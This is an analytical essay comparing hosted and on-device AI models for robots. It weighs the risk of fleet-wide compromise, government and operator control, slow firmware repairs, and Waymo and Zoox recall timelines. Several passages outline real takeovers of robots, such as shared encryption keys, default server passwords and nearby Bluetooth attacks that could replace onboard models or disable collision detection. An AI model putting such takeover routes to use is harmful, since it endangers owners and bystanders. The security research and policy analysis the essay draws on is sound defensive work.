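The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that included rivals of Microsoft, published the paper. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. If each host faces the same risk of attack, central hosting doesn't change the average number of robots an attacker takes over. Suppose one host runs all 10,000 robots and has a 1% chance each year of being taken over. On average, the attacker gets 100 robots a year. If 100 companies run 100 robots each, with the same 1% risk and no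 connection between them, the average is also 100 robots a year.

But central hosting makes successful attacks rarer and larger. With 100 companies, there is a 63% chance in any year that an attacker takes over at least one fleet, nearly always gaining a few hundred robots at most. With one host, the chance is 1% a year, but the attacker gets all 10,000. A city's hospitals and police could deal with 100 dangerous robots in a day but might not be able to deal with 10,000, in which case the single large attack would do more harm per robot.

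Critics of the 2003 paper doubted that diversity was practical. Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, told the Associated Press in 2004 that wider use of Linux would only create a "duoculture", which would hardly deter attackers. He thought that real diversity would take thousands of operating systems and that connecting them all would be nearly impossible. The objection is weaker if the aim is to limit damage, because an attack on one of two equal fleets with separate weaknesses would still leave half of the robots working.

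Fred Schneider and Kenneth Birman gave a fuller reply in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They pointed out that many attacks succeed because a computer is badly set up, and that a uniform system is easier to set up well and keep that way. For attacks on flaws in the software itself, they recommended automated diversity, in which computers run the same program but each arranges it differently in memory, so an attack written for one is likely to fail on another.

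Their first point favors a large host, which can afford specialists that a company with 100 robots can't. If attackers succeed three times as often against small companies, the average in the example rises from 100 compromised robots a year to 300. Automated diversity helps the host less, because it can protect the program that runs an AI model, but the model's weights are the same however the computer arranges them. If a photograph on a fridge misleads the model in one kitchen, the same photograph would still mislead it in every other kitchen.

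The 2003 paper's argument supports having several independent providers, wherever their models run, so it doesn't favour on-device models as such either. If a manufacturer copies the same weights onto 10,000 robots, those robots share the model's flaws just as the Windows computers shared theirs. A shared flaw can be exploited widely even without a central server. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. A host could have applied that fix to every machine it ran. Hosting makes it easier to remove a shared flaw, but it also creates a shared point of control that separate copies needn't have.

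### Operators and governments

Better security keeps intruders out, but it doesn't prevent misuse by people with authorized access, whose commands are valid and come from the right server. The operator of a fleet could use its robots to spy on their owners, or switch them off during a dispute. A government with power over the operator could order it to do either.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell misuse from carelessness. In 2025, researchers found that the Chinese company Unitree had left an undisclosed service in one of its robots that could give outsiders access. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), one of the researchers said they couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to create a surveillance backdoor or had designed the system badly. John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, called it intentional. The backdoor was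 dangerous either way, because an attacker can use a careless backdoor as easily as a deliberate one.

The US government acted on concerns like these on 28 July 2026. Its communications regulator, the FCC, put "advanced robotic devices" made abroad on a register of equipment it considers a security risk, known as the Covered List. This stops new models from getting the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC defines these devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the listing also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers. It applies to every foreign country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says lawyers and others widely understand China to be the target.

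The FCC can make such a listing only when national security agencies direct it to. In reasoning quoted in the FCC's fact sheet (2026), the agencies wrote that robots' network connections create openings for attacks that can "manipulate the data and physical operation" of a robot. They also warned that hostile actors could exploit the data robots collect to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". On the same day, the FCC listed foreign power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The agencies named the inverters' manufacturers themselves as a danger, because foreign firms might be able to turn the inverters off.

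Antipov (2026), in *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности*, summarises the agencies' full document on robots, which covers attackers who take over remote control or distribute dangerous wireless updates. It also covers foreign companies that could withhold parts, disrupt maintenance or interfere with important robots at a time they choose. A hosted model would give a foreign company another way to interfere, since it could change or withdraw the model without sending the robot an update.

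The agencies' main example, a set of flaws in Unitree's humanoids known as UniPwn, supports only part of this reasoning. Attackers could use the flaws to take over one robot and, from it, infect others nearby. The infection could spread without Unitree's servers, so moving the AI model onto the robot wouldn't have prevented it. In a statement added to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) on 29 September 2025, Unitree said it had completed most of the repairs and would send them out soon. The flaws show that strangers could take over humanoids, but they are not evidence that a manufacturer or a government has done so through a central channel.

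The listing is also an imperfect remedy for central control. It depends on where a robot is made, and the FCC's fact sheet sets no rule about where the robot's AI model runs. Antipov reports that foreign companies can still make robots in the United States, as Hyundai's Boston Dynamics does. Americans can keep the foreign robots they already own, and shops can keep selling robot types the FCC approved earlier. The Department of War can exempt devices it judges safe.

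Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes an FCC public notice that lets robots already authorised in the United States receive software updates, including security fixes, until at least 1 January 2029. The agencies had warned about dangerous updates, but blocking updates would have left the robots' known flaws in place. For now, American owners of these robots depend on the same foreign manufacturers to fix those flaws.

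## Why on-device models may be safer

An intruder on a host's servers can change a robot only because the robot gets its model from those servers. If a robot stores its own model and accepts no remote changes, neither an intruder nor a bad release can alter the model through the servers. However, the owner also loses the host's quick repairs.

### Working without a network

Home internet connections drop now and then, and a hosted robot then loses its model in the middle of whatever it is doing. Suppose each of the 10,000 homes loses its connection once a week, at a random moment, and each robot spends ten minutes a day holding a hot pan. About ten hosted robots a day would lose their model while holding one, whereas a robot with an on-device model could carry on and put the pan down. If every failed fallback led to a burn, the fallback would have to work in at least three cases out of four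 to keep outages from causing more burns than the fault in the earlier example, which caused 2.4 a day.

Pictures of the owner's kitchen can also stay in the house, where an outsider like Azdoufal can't collect them from a company's servers.

### Keeping a version that works

When a hospital tests a delivery robot, it learns about one version of the robot's model. If the robot makes 3,000 trips without hitting anyone, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one collision per 1,000 trips (roughly three divided by the number of collision-free trips). A new version might be better or worse, and the hospital would need another 3,000 collision-free trips to be equally sure of it. With an on-device model and no forced updates, the hospital decides when to run those trips. By contrast, Google gave users of its hosted ER 1.5 preview 16 days to move off it.

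But a version that passed its tests can still have faults. A fault that causes a collision once in 10,000 trips has a 74% chance of causing none in 3,000 trips. At 100 trips a day, it would then cause a collision about once every 100 days for as long as the hospital kept that version.

Owners can also adapt an on-device model to their own work. Parada (2025) says developers can teach Google's first on-device VLA a new task with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations, in the announcement *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*. A restaurant could, for example, train the model on its own pans. Such training makes later repairs harder, because if Google corrected a fault in the original model, the restaurant would probably have to train the corrected model on its pans again and repeat its tests.

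### What a smaller model may lose

The smaller models that fit on a robot's computer may perform worse. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes the first version as performing similarly to the flagship Gemini Robotics model, but the charts in Parada's announcement, published the same day, show a gap that varies with the test. In unfamiliar situations, the flagship succeeded 60% to 75% of the time and the on-device model about 52% to 74%. After brief training on new tasks, such as zipping a lunch box or pouring salad dressing, the flagship succeeded 80% of the time and the on-device model about 68%. The on-device model therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on the new tasks, though failures at tasks like these are unlikely to injure anyone.

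On-device models are improving quickly. Google DeepMind adapted the 2025 and 2026 versions of its model to two kinds of robot left out of the main training. Success rates rose from 7% and 33% with the 2025 version to 53% and 76% with the 2026 version. An owner who kept the 2025 version to avoid retesting would have missed that improvement. Even the newer model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training data and with robots that have many joints. Google DeepMind tested it mainly on two-armed robots standing in place, so its safety results don't cover robots that walk, such as one carrying a hot pan across a kitchen.

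The smaller model may also need help with judgement. A robot can set a pan down gently, without hitting anything, and still leave it within a toddler's reach. To avoid that, it has to recognise that the pan is hot and that toddlers grab things. Google calls this semantic safety, and it is why both model cards recommend pairing the VLA with an embodied reasoning model.

Parada says that in 2025 Google itself handled semantic safety through the Live API, a hosted service that lets software exchange speech, images and text with a Gemini model in real time. A robot with an on-device VLA may therefore still depend on a server for part of its safety. If the network fails, the VLA can still lift the pan, but the robot can't reach the model that would have detected the toddler. It could then be more dangerous than a hosted robot that stops when it loses its connection.

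A developer can avoid this by putting a reasoning model on the robot as well, if the robot's computer can run both. Neither card says that the reasoning model has to be hosted, although Google hosts its own ER 2. A simpler solution is to make the robot refuse risky tasks whenever it can't reach the server, so it could keep folding towels but wouldn't handle pans.

### Whether attackers have to take robots one at a time

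If an attacker had to spend an hour near each robot, taking over 10,000 of them would require more than a year of continuous work. One stolen login might be enough to take over the same number through a central host. Supporters of on-device models also claim that an accident with one robot doesn't make an accident with another more likely, but that is doubtful because the robots run identical copies of the weights.

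The claim about attackers assumes that breaking into one robot doesn't help with the others, which is false for some robots that run their own software. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a robot lawnmower made by Hookii. They gained full control of one mower through a debugging service that had no password, and found login details on it that Hookii had used for its whole fleet. Those details got them into the company's message server, where the administrator's password was still the factory default. They could see 267 connected mowers and had the access to send commands to any of them.

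Shark's robot vacuums had a similar flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher known as tokay0 took the digital certificate that identifies one vacuum to a server, and could use it to command other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Tokay0 tested this only on two vacuums bought for the purpose, but in 24 hours of watching one region, saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers.

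In both cases, the attacker starts with one robot and reaches the rest through a central channel. Moving the AI model onto the robot doesn't help if the robot still takes commands from a shared server and any robot's credentials work for all of them. Giving each mower its own login, valid only for that mower, would have removed Hookii's shared key, but the server's default password would still have been a danger.

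Robots can also infect each other without a server. UniPwn, a set of Unitree flaws that researchers published in September 2025, affected two of the company's robot dogs and two of its humanoids. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, attributes this to the four models' shared firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that every G1 humanoid, along with other Unitree models, had the same built-in encryption key. Anyone who knew the key could take over a robot within Bluetooth range.

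The researchers expected infected robots to spread the attack automatically, but their published example only made a robot restart, according to IEEE RAS. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that any spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots.

Stronger evidence came on 27 August 2026, when the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the G1. Both work on firmware up to version 1.5.2. The first requires access to the robot's local network but no login, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's list of known flaws. For the second, an attacker only has to be nearby, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). Before a repair in July, the attacker also needed a free Unitree account.

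Either method gave full control of the computer that moves the robot. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an attacker could use it to spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the onboard AI models, or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. An on-device model is therefore safe from an intruder on a distant server only as long as nobody nearby can get into the robot.

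Laflamme also found that a hacked G1 could attack another G1 in range. He tested this on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an infection would spread. In a warehouse with 50 G1s, it could plausibly reach all of them. Household robots in detached houses would mostly be out of each other's range, so the claim that attackers have to hack robots one at a time is more plausible there, though it may not be true in a block of flats.

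### Repairs that owners have to install

Unitree's response to Laflamme lets us compare repairing a server with repairing robots. Part of the Bluetooth attack relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which helped any logged-in user recover a robot's secret key without checking that the user owned the robot. Laflamme found this in May 2026, and Unitree added the check in July. This stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, and owners didn't have to do anything.

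The faults in the robot's firmware took longer to fix. When Laflamme published his findings in August, owners still had no firmware version they could be sure was safe, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. says this version reportedly blocks the attack, but that Laflamme has not checked it himself.

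Unitree's server repair was ready weeks before the firmware repair, but it still took about two months. It also couldn't stop someone who had obtained a robot's key before July from using that key on firmware with the old faults.

An earlier fix also took nearly four months. Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai Peng, contacted Unitree about flaws in its Go2 robot dog on 29 October 2025. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) reports that Unitree sent out repairs over the internet on 24 February 2026. Unitree will probably leave one of the flaws unfixed in the Go2's EDU version because of how customers use that version.

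The Go2 case also shows that a robot can be vulnerable whether or not its owner installs updates. The researchers' first attack worked on firmware version 1.1.7 but failed on the newer 1.1.11, except on the EDU version of the robot. The same day, they found another way into 1.1.11.

Some makers don't fix flaws in their robots at all. The security company IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), four replied. Two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw was fixed more than a year later. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a powered exoskeleton made by Hypershell, the company told them it was not accepting reports of flaws. The owner of such a product can test one version and keep it, but has no better version to move to.

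In a database launched on 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, compiled publicly known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports confirmed repairs for 127 of 255 robot flaws, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some repairs may exist without public confirmation, so the true share for robots could be higher.

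These figures count repairs that makers have released. The share of robots that get a repair is smaller because some owners never install updates, and there is little public evidence on how many owners don't. Many computer owners had not installed the fix that would have stopped the Slammer worm, but fixes may reach a larger share of household robots if they update automatically.

If owners leave 30% of the 10,000 robots without the hot-pan repair, those 3,000 robots cause about 263 burns a year for as long as they stay in use. The 90-day rollout in the earlier example caused 108 extra burns in total.

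An attacker can also prevent a repair. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, told IEEE RAS that malicious software on a Unitree robot could steal data and block new firmware without the owner noticing. The owner might then need to have the robot repaired by hand.

### More flaws, found sooner

An unknown flaw can stay on a robot for years without anyone exploiting it, but software that finds flaws automatically makes this less likely. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent the product names of the Hookii mower, the Hypershell exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. With a human operator guiding it, the agent found 38 flaws. One could let someone within about 70 metres switch off the window cleaner's suction while the robot is attached to a window.

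The team estimates that the agent worked three to five times faster than experts would have. They also write that finding these flaws would once have taken months, but in their own comparison, a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. The timings were not controlled measurements, and most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent.

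IOActive, whose researcher was a co-author, argues that the bigger change is that a lack of expertise no longer stops attackers. That is plausible, but security specialists ran these tests, so the results don't show how far a beginner would get.

Other software shows a rise too. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and descriptions of flaws published online from January to mid-August 2026, already 87% of the total for 2025. AI accounts for part of the increase, but much of what it produces is useless to attackers. VulnCheck most often rejects entries because they contain no attack code.

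Makers can use the same tools to find their own flaws first. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in existing code without hints, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. They also found new bugs, several of which developers have already fixed. A maker of on-device models that finds more flaws this way also has more fixes to install on its robots.

A repair can even increase the danger to robots that don't have it yet. An attacker can compare the old and new software to work out what the maker corrected, then look for robots still running the old version. The earlier estimate of burns assumed that a fault does harm at a constant rate until the last robot is repaired. That is reasonable for accidents, but attacks may become more frequent once a flaw is public, so the last robots to update may face the greatest risk. If a host replaces its only copy of a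 flawed model, attackers have no old version to find.

### The European limit on never updating

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will soon restrict the sale of robots that nobody updates. It covers products that contain software and connect to a device or network, including most commercial robots. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 (EU Monitor, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024).

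From December 2027, a manufacturer may not put a robot on the EU market with known exploitable flaws, and it must be able to correct flaws found later through security updates. It must support the robot for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time, and switch on automatic updates by default where they are applicable. Robots that reached the market before December 2027 are exempt from these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still covers them.

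The duties fall on the manufacturer, and owners can refuse updates. Annex I of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" and a way to postpone updates. The hospital could therefore keep the version it tested. Most household owners will probably leave automatic updates on. This gives them faster repairs but keeps a central channel open on robots that might otherwise have had none.

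The Act's duty to provide security updates covers only vulnerabilities, which it defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. That duty wouldn't oblige the maker to repair a model that mishandles hot pans with no attacker involved. Other product-safety laws deal with accidents of that kind.

For owners who want to keep a tested model, the most useful rule may be that manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. The hospital could then accept a repair to its robot's Bluetooth software and keep the same weights. But if the flaw is in the weights, as when a photograph on a fridge misleads the model, the repair may require new weights. These could also change the robot's behaviour in other situations, so the hospital would have to start its 3,000 trips again.

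## How long fleet-wide repairs take and whether they work

The repair times in the hot-pan examples were invented. Robotaxi companies report real ones, because US law requires them to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, when they find a safety defect and what they did about it. The most useful reports come from Waymo, which has about 4,500 driverless cars.

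Waymo's driving model runs in each car rather than on a central server, and Waymo updates it remotely. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about central repair, not about hosting. Waymo is unusually well placed to make such repairs because it owns every car, knows which software each one has, and never has to wait for an owner to accept an update. A company that sells household robots would probably be slower. Hosting the model centrally would save only the time it takes to install a repair.

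This process is legally a recall, although the cars don't have to be taken in for repair. The date of a recall is a poor guide to the date of the repair. When Waymo filed the report for one recall of 3,067 robotaxis, all of them had been driving with the new software for more than three weeks. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) incorrectly describes that recall as having "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road".

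### Eight weeks to repair a school-bus fault

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and stay stopped while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past to get out of the way.

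The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company recognised it only later as the first known case of the fault. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a correction. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

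The repair was complete 56 days after the first known event, and the rollout took 12 of those days. If the rollout went at an even pace, half the fleet on average still had the fault during that time, so by the exposure formula an instant rollout would have prevented about 12% of the expected violations. The other 88% came while Waymo was recognising the fault, diagnosing it and testing the correction. Central hosting might have prevented less than 12%, because Waymo spread out the installation deliberately and a careful host might do the same.

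A rollback like OpenAI's might have helped more, because the August release introduced the fault and the previous release presumably didn't have it. Waymo mentions neither a rollback nor an interim restriction in its report, and its cars kept driving with the fault until they received the new software.

On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyers sent a letter demanding that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, about a third of the day, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo thought its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall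 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo could have chosen something narrower. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using school bus tracking apps to keep the cars away from the buses. He says that, as far as outsiders know, Waymo did neither.

The safety argument against a broad restriction is much weaker against a narrow one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeats Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a ban during school hours would push passengers into more dangerous cars. Taking another street while a bus is stopped adds a minute or two to the trip.

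### Whether the school-bus repair worked

Austin's letter reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one violation, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Some of the five cars may not yet have had the correction when they committed these violations, because 5 November was also the first day of the rollout. The violations therefore don't prove that the repair failed. Violations after 17 November are better evidence of whether it worked, because every car had the correction by then. In *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, Shepardson (2025) reports Waymo's view in early December that the updates had meaningfully improved performance.

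Cars with the correction kept passing school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not yet reached a finding.

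The fact that most incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the repair was longer. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. If the incidents continued until the end of March, the period after the repair lasted another 15 or so school weeks. At a constant weekly rate, about 65% of incidents would then have come after the repair, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had roughly halved. The true share isn't public because NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small site that read the filing.

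The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but many violations don't lead to citations. Waymo's first known event didn't. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because buses there carry cameras that record passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see the car. Schools also close for the summer, which accounts for much of the time since March.

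A repair like this could take months to confirm from violation records alone. Austin was recording 1.5 violations a week. By the same rule used to calculate the hospital's 3,000 trips, two school weeks without a violation would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth would take 20 school weeks without a violation, more than half a school year. Waymo couldn't have known from Austin's records in early December whether it had nearly eliminated the problem. It could test the correction in other ways, such as replaying recorded encounters, but its testing of the August release hadn't prevented the violations.

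Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can trust a company's word that the next one works. He also argues that Waymo should have caught the fault earlier if it had been there all along, and that if it was new, the millions of safe miles driven by earlier software were no guide to how the new software would behave near a school bus. Waymo's recall report shows that the fault it describes was new. Each new version of a hosted robot model likewise starts with less evidence behind it than the version it replaces.

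The comparison with human drivers is disputed. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. According to Koopman, the company says its cars were better than human drivers even before the repair. He estimates they were perhaps ten times worse, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, so it can't settle the matter. The comparison is also about how safe the cars are overall, so it doesn't show whether the repair changed anything.

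### The wrong answer from Michigan

At least one violation after the repair had a cause that new driving software might not have fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Nobody was hurt.

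The car had behaved correctly until a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. To prevent a repeat, Waymo could train its remote workers better, show them clearer pictures, or have the car stay stopped when its cameras detect flashing lights, whatever the worker says. Only the last option would change the car's software.

This incident also resembles hosting more closely than the rest of Waymo's record does, because the car sent a query over a network and acted on the reply, as a robot with a hosted planner would. A robot about to put down a hot pan could query a server about whether a child is nearby, get a wrong "no", and put the pan down even though its own camera shows a child's hand. Correcting the robot's model wouldn't help much if the robot always follows the server's answer.

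The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause of this incident. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would be 2027 or early 2028. The investigators may well find that several things went wrong in the other incidents. The Austin and Atlanta schools together reported 25 violations by late 2025, about twice the number of citations Waymo attributed to the August release. Not every violation leads to a citation, and the counts end on different dates, but some of the remaining violations may have had causes that the November correction did not address.

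### A flood fault restricted on the day it appeared

Waymo reacted much faster to a fault involving floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, in San Antonio according to TTNews. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway.

That same day Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars that could have done the same. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used its weather controls and changed the cars' maps, which kept them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall.

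None of this enabled the cars to stop for deep water. Waymo said in its report that it was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report once it was ready. No amended report appears to be public as of early December, more than seven months after the incident. Waymo may have improved the software without filing the report, but outsiders cannot tell.

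The restriction also failed to keep every car out of floodwater. On 20 May, a month after it took effect, a Waymo was stranded in Atlanta, and the company paused service in several cities. Such a rule works only if the company predicts where the water will be. Rain can flood a street that is not marked as risky on any map, and a car on that street still has the original fault. The hot-pan filter is easier to apply because the robot's task and camera images can show that a pan is involved before the robot touches it, whereas Waymo had to forecast the danger before sending the car.

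On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand. It paused the whole service at about 11 a.m., after cars got into trouble in two places, and had not resumed it by 3 p.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) confirms the suspension.

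One of the two cars stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes it blocking one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Stopping was better than driving into deep water, and this car didn't show the fault from April, which also concerned faster roads. But stopping caused a different problem, which gets worse as the fleet grows. One stopped car delays a queue of drivers. If every robotaxi in a flooded city stops where it is, fire engines may not get through. The second car was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, and it isn't clear whether it drove into the water or the water rose around it.

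### Freeway roadworks and a fault that came back

A third Waymo fault, involving roadworks on freeways, shows what can happen when a company lifts a restriction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates for the fault's first few months.

On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did so on 19 April. A Waymo committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May until its engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

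The engineers concluded that the cars had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which a car left its place behind the stop line to avoid blocking the bus. In each case the car put a reasonable goal ahead of a more important one. Such faults are hard to repair because engineers who change the priorities for one situation have to check that they haven't disrupted the priorities in others.

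Waymo started installing new software on 16 June, four weeks after the second restriction. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June. The software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight, and slow the car when it might be driving through them.

By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. On 10 November, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing freeway traffic and drove briefly on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which it said had continued despite corrective actions (Paoletto,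 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also restricted its freeway driving in other states.

In late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes, and it has no final remedy yet. On the same day it issued another recall because cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had repaired that fault before filing the notice.

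The June repair may have removed one cause of the incidents but not another, in which case construction workers would still have been at risk. The published count starts on 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed, and Waymo hasn't said whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as those in May.

The autumn incidents also show that a company that can change its whole fleet quickly may not do so. Waymo restricted every affected car within a day of the San Antonio flood and within a day of the Bay Area incidents in May. In the autumn, with the same technology, up to six weeks passed between the first counted incident and the restriction, which in California was ordered by the state. Because the eight autumn incidents were spread over five weeks, they may have looked like isolated mistakes, unlike the seven that happened in one day in May.

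### A rare fault and a simple one

Zoox recalled the software in its 105 cars after a single incident in heavy smoke, so it is hard to tell whether the update works on real streets. Waymo's problem with school buses involved many more incidents, which gave people more evidence to argue over.

Suppose the old software would have caused one such incident every six months across Zoox's fleet. Zoox would need 18 months without an incident before it could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Until then, it has to rely on simulations and on staged tests, where engineers choose what the smoke looks like. A company with a fleet the size of Waymo's, and the same fault at the same rate per car, could reach that confidence in about 13 days, so large fleets help with checking repairs as well as finding faults.

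DJI's Romo robot vacuums had a much simpler fault. The company's servers didn't properly check which vacuums a login belonged to, which let Azdoufal reach nearly 7,000 of them. DJI sent out automatic repairs on 8 and 10 February 2026, but some other flaws remained.

A repair like this is easy to test by trying the old login on a stranger's vacuum and seeing whether the server still accepts it. A driving fault has no equivalent test, because a car that waits correctly for one school bus may still pass the next one in different light or traffic. Even a simple server repair isn't always quick. Unitree took about two months to add a similar check to its cloud service.

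A company that hosts a robot's model will have faults in both the model and the software around it. The software controls who can command which robot, and the host can correct an error there and test the fix within hours. An error in how the model recognizes a hot pan can't be corrected by changing one line. The host should expect to spend about as long diagnosing such faults and testing the fixes as Waymo does.

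### Restricting robots and correcting them

The table measures each time from the first known event in that episode.

| Fault | Detection | Restriction | Repair | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Cause found within 38 days | None reported | 56 days | More violations followed; NHTSA is investigating |
| Waymo, flooded roads, April 2026 | Same day | Same day | No final repair public after 229 days | Nothing to check yet |
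| Waymo, freeway roadworks, May 2026 | Within 1 day | 1 day | 42 days | Similar incidents by October |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Date not public | Up to 41 days | No final repair yet | Nothing to check yet |
| Zoox, heavy smoke, June 2026 | One event | None reported | Recall in July | Too few events to tell |
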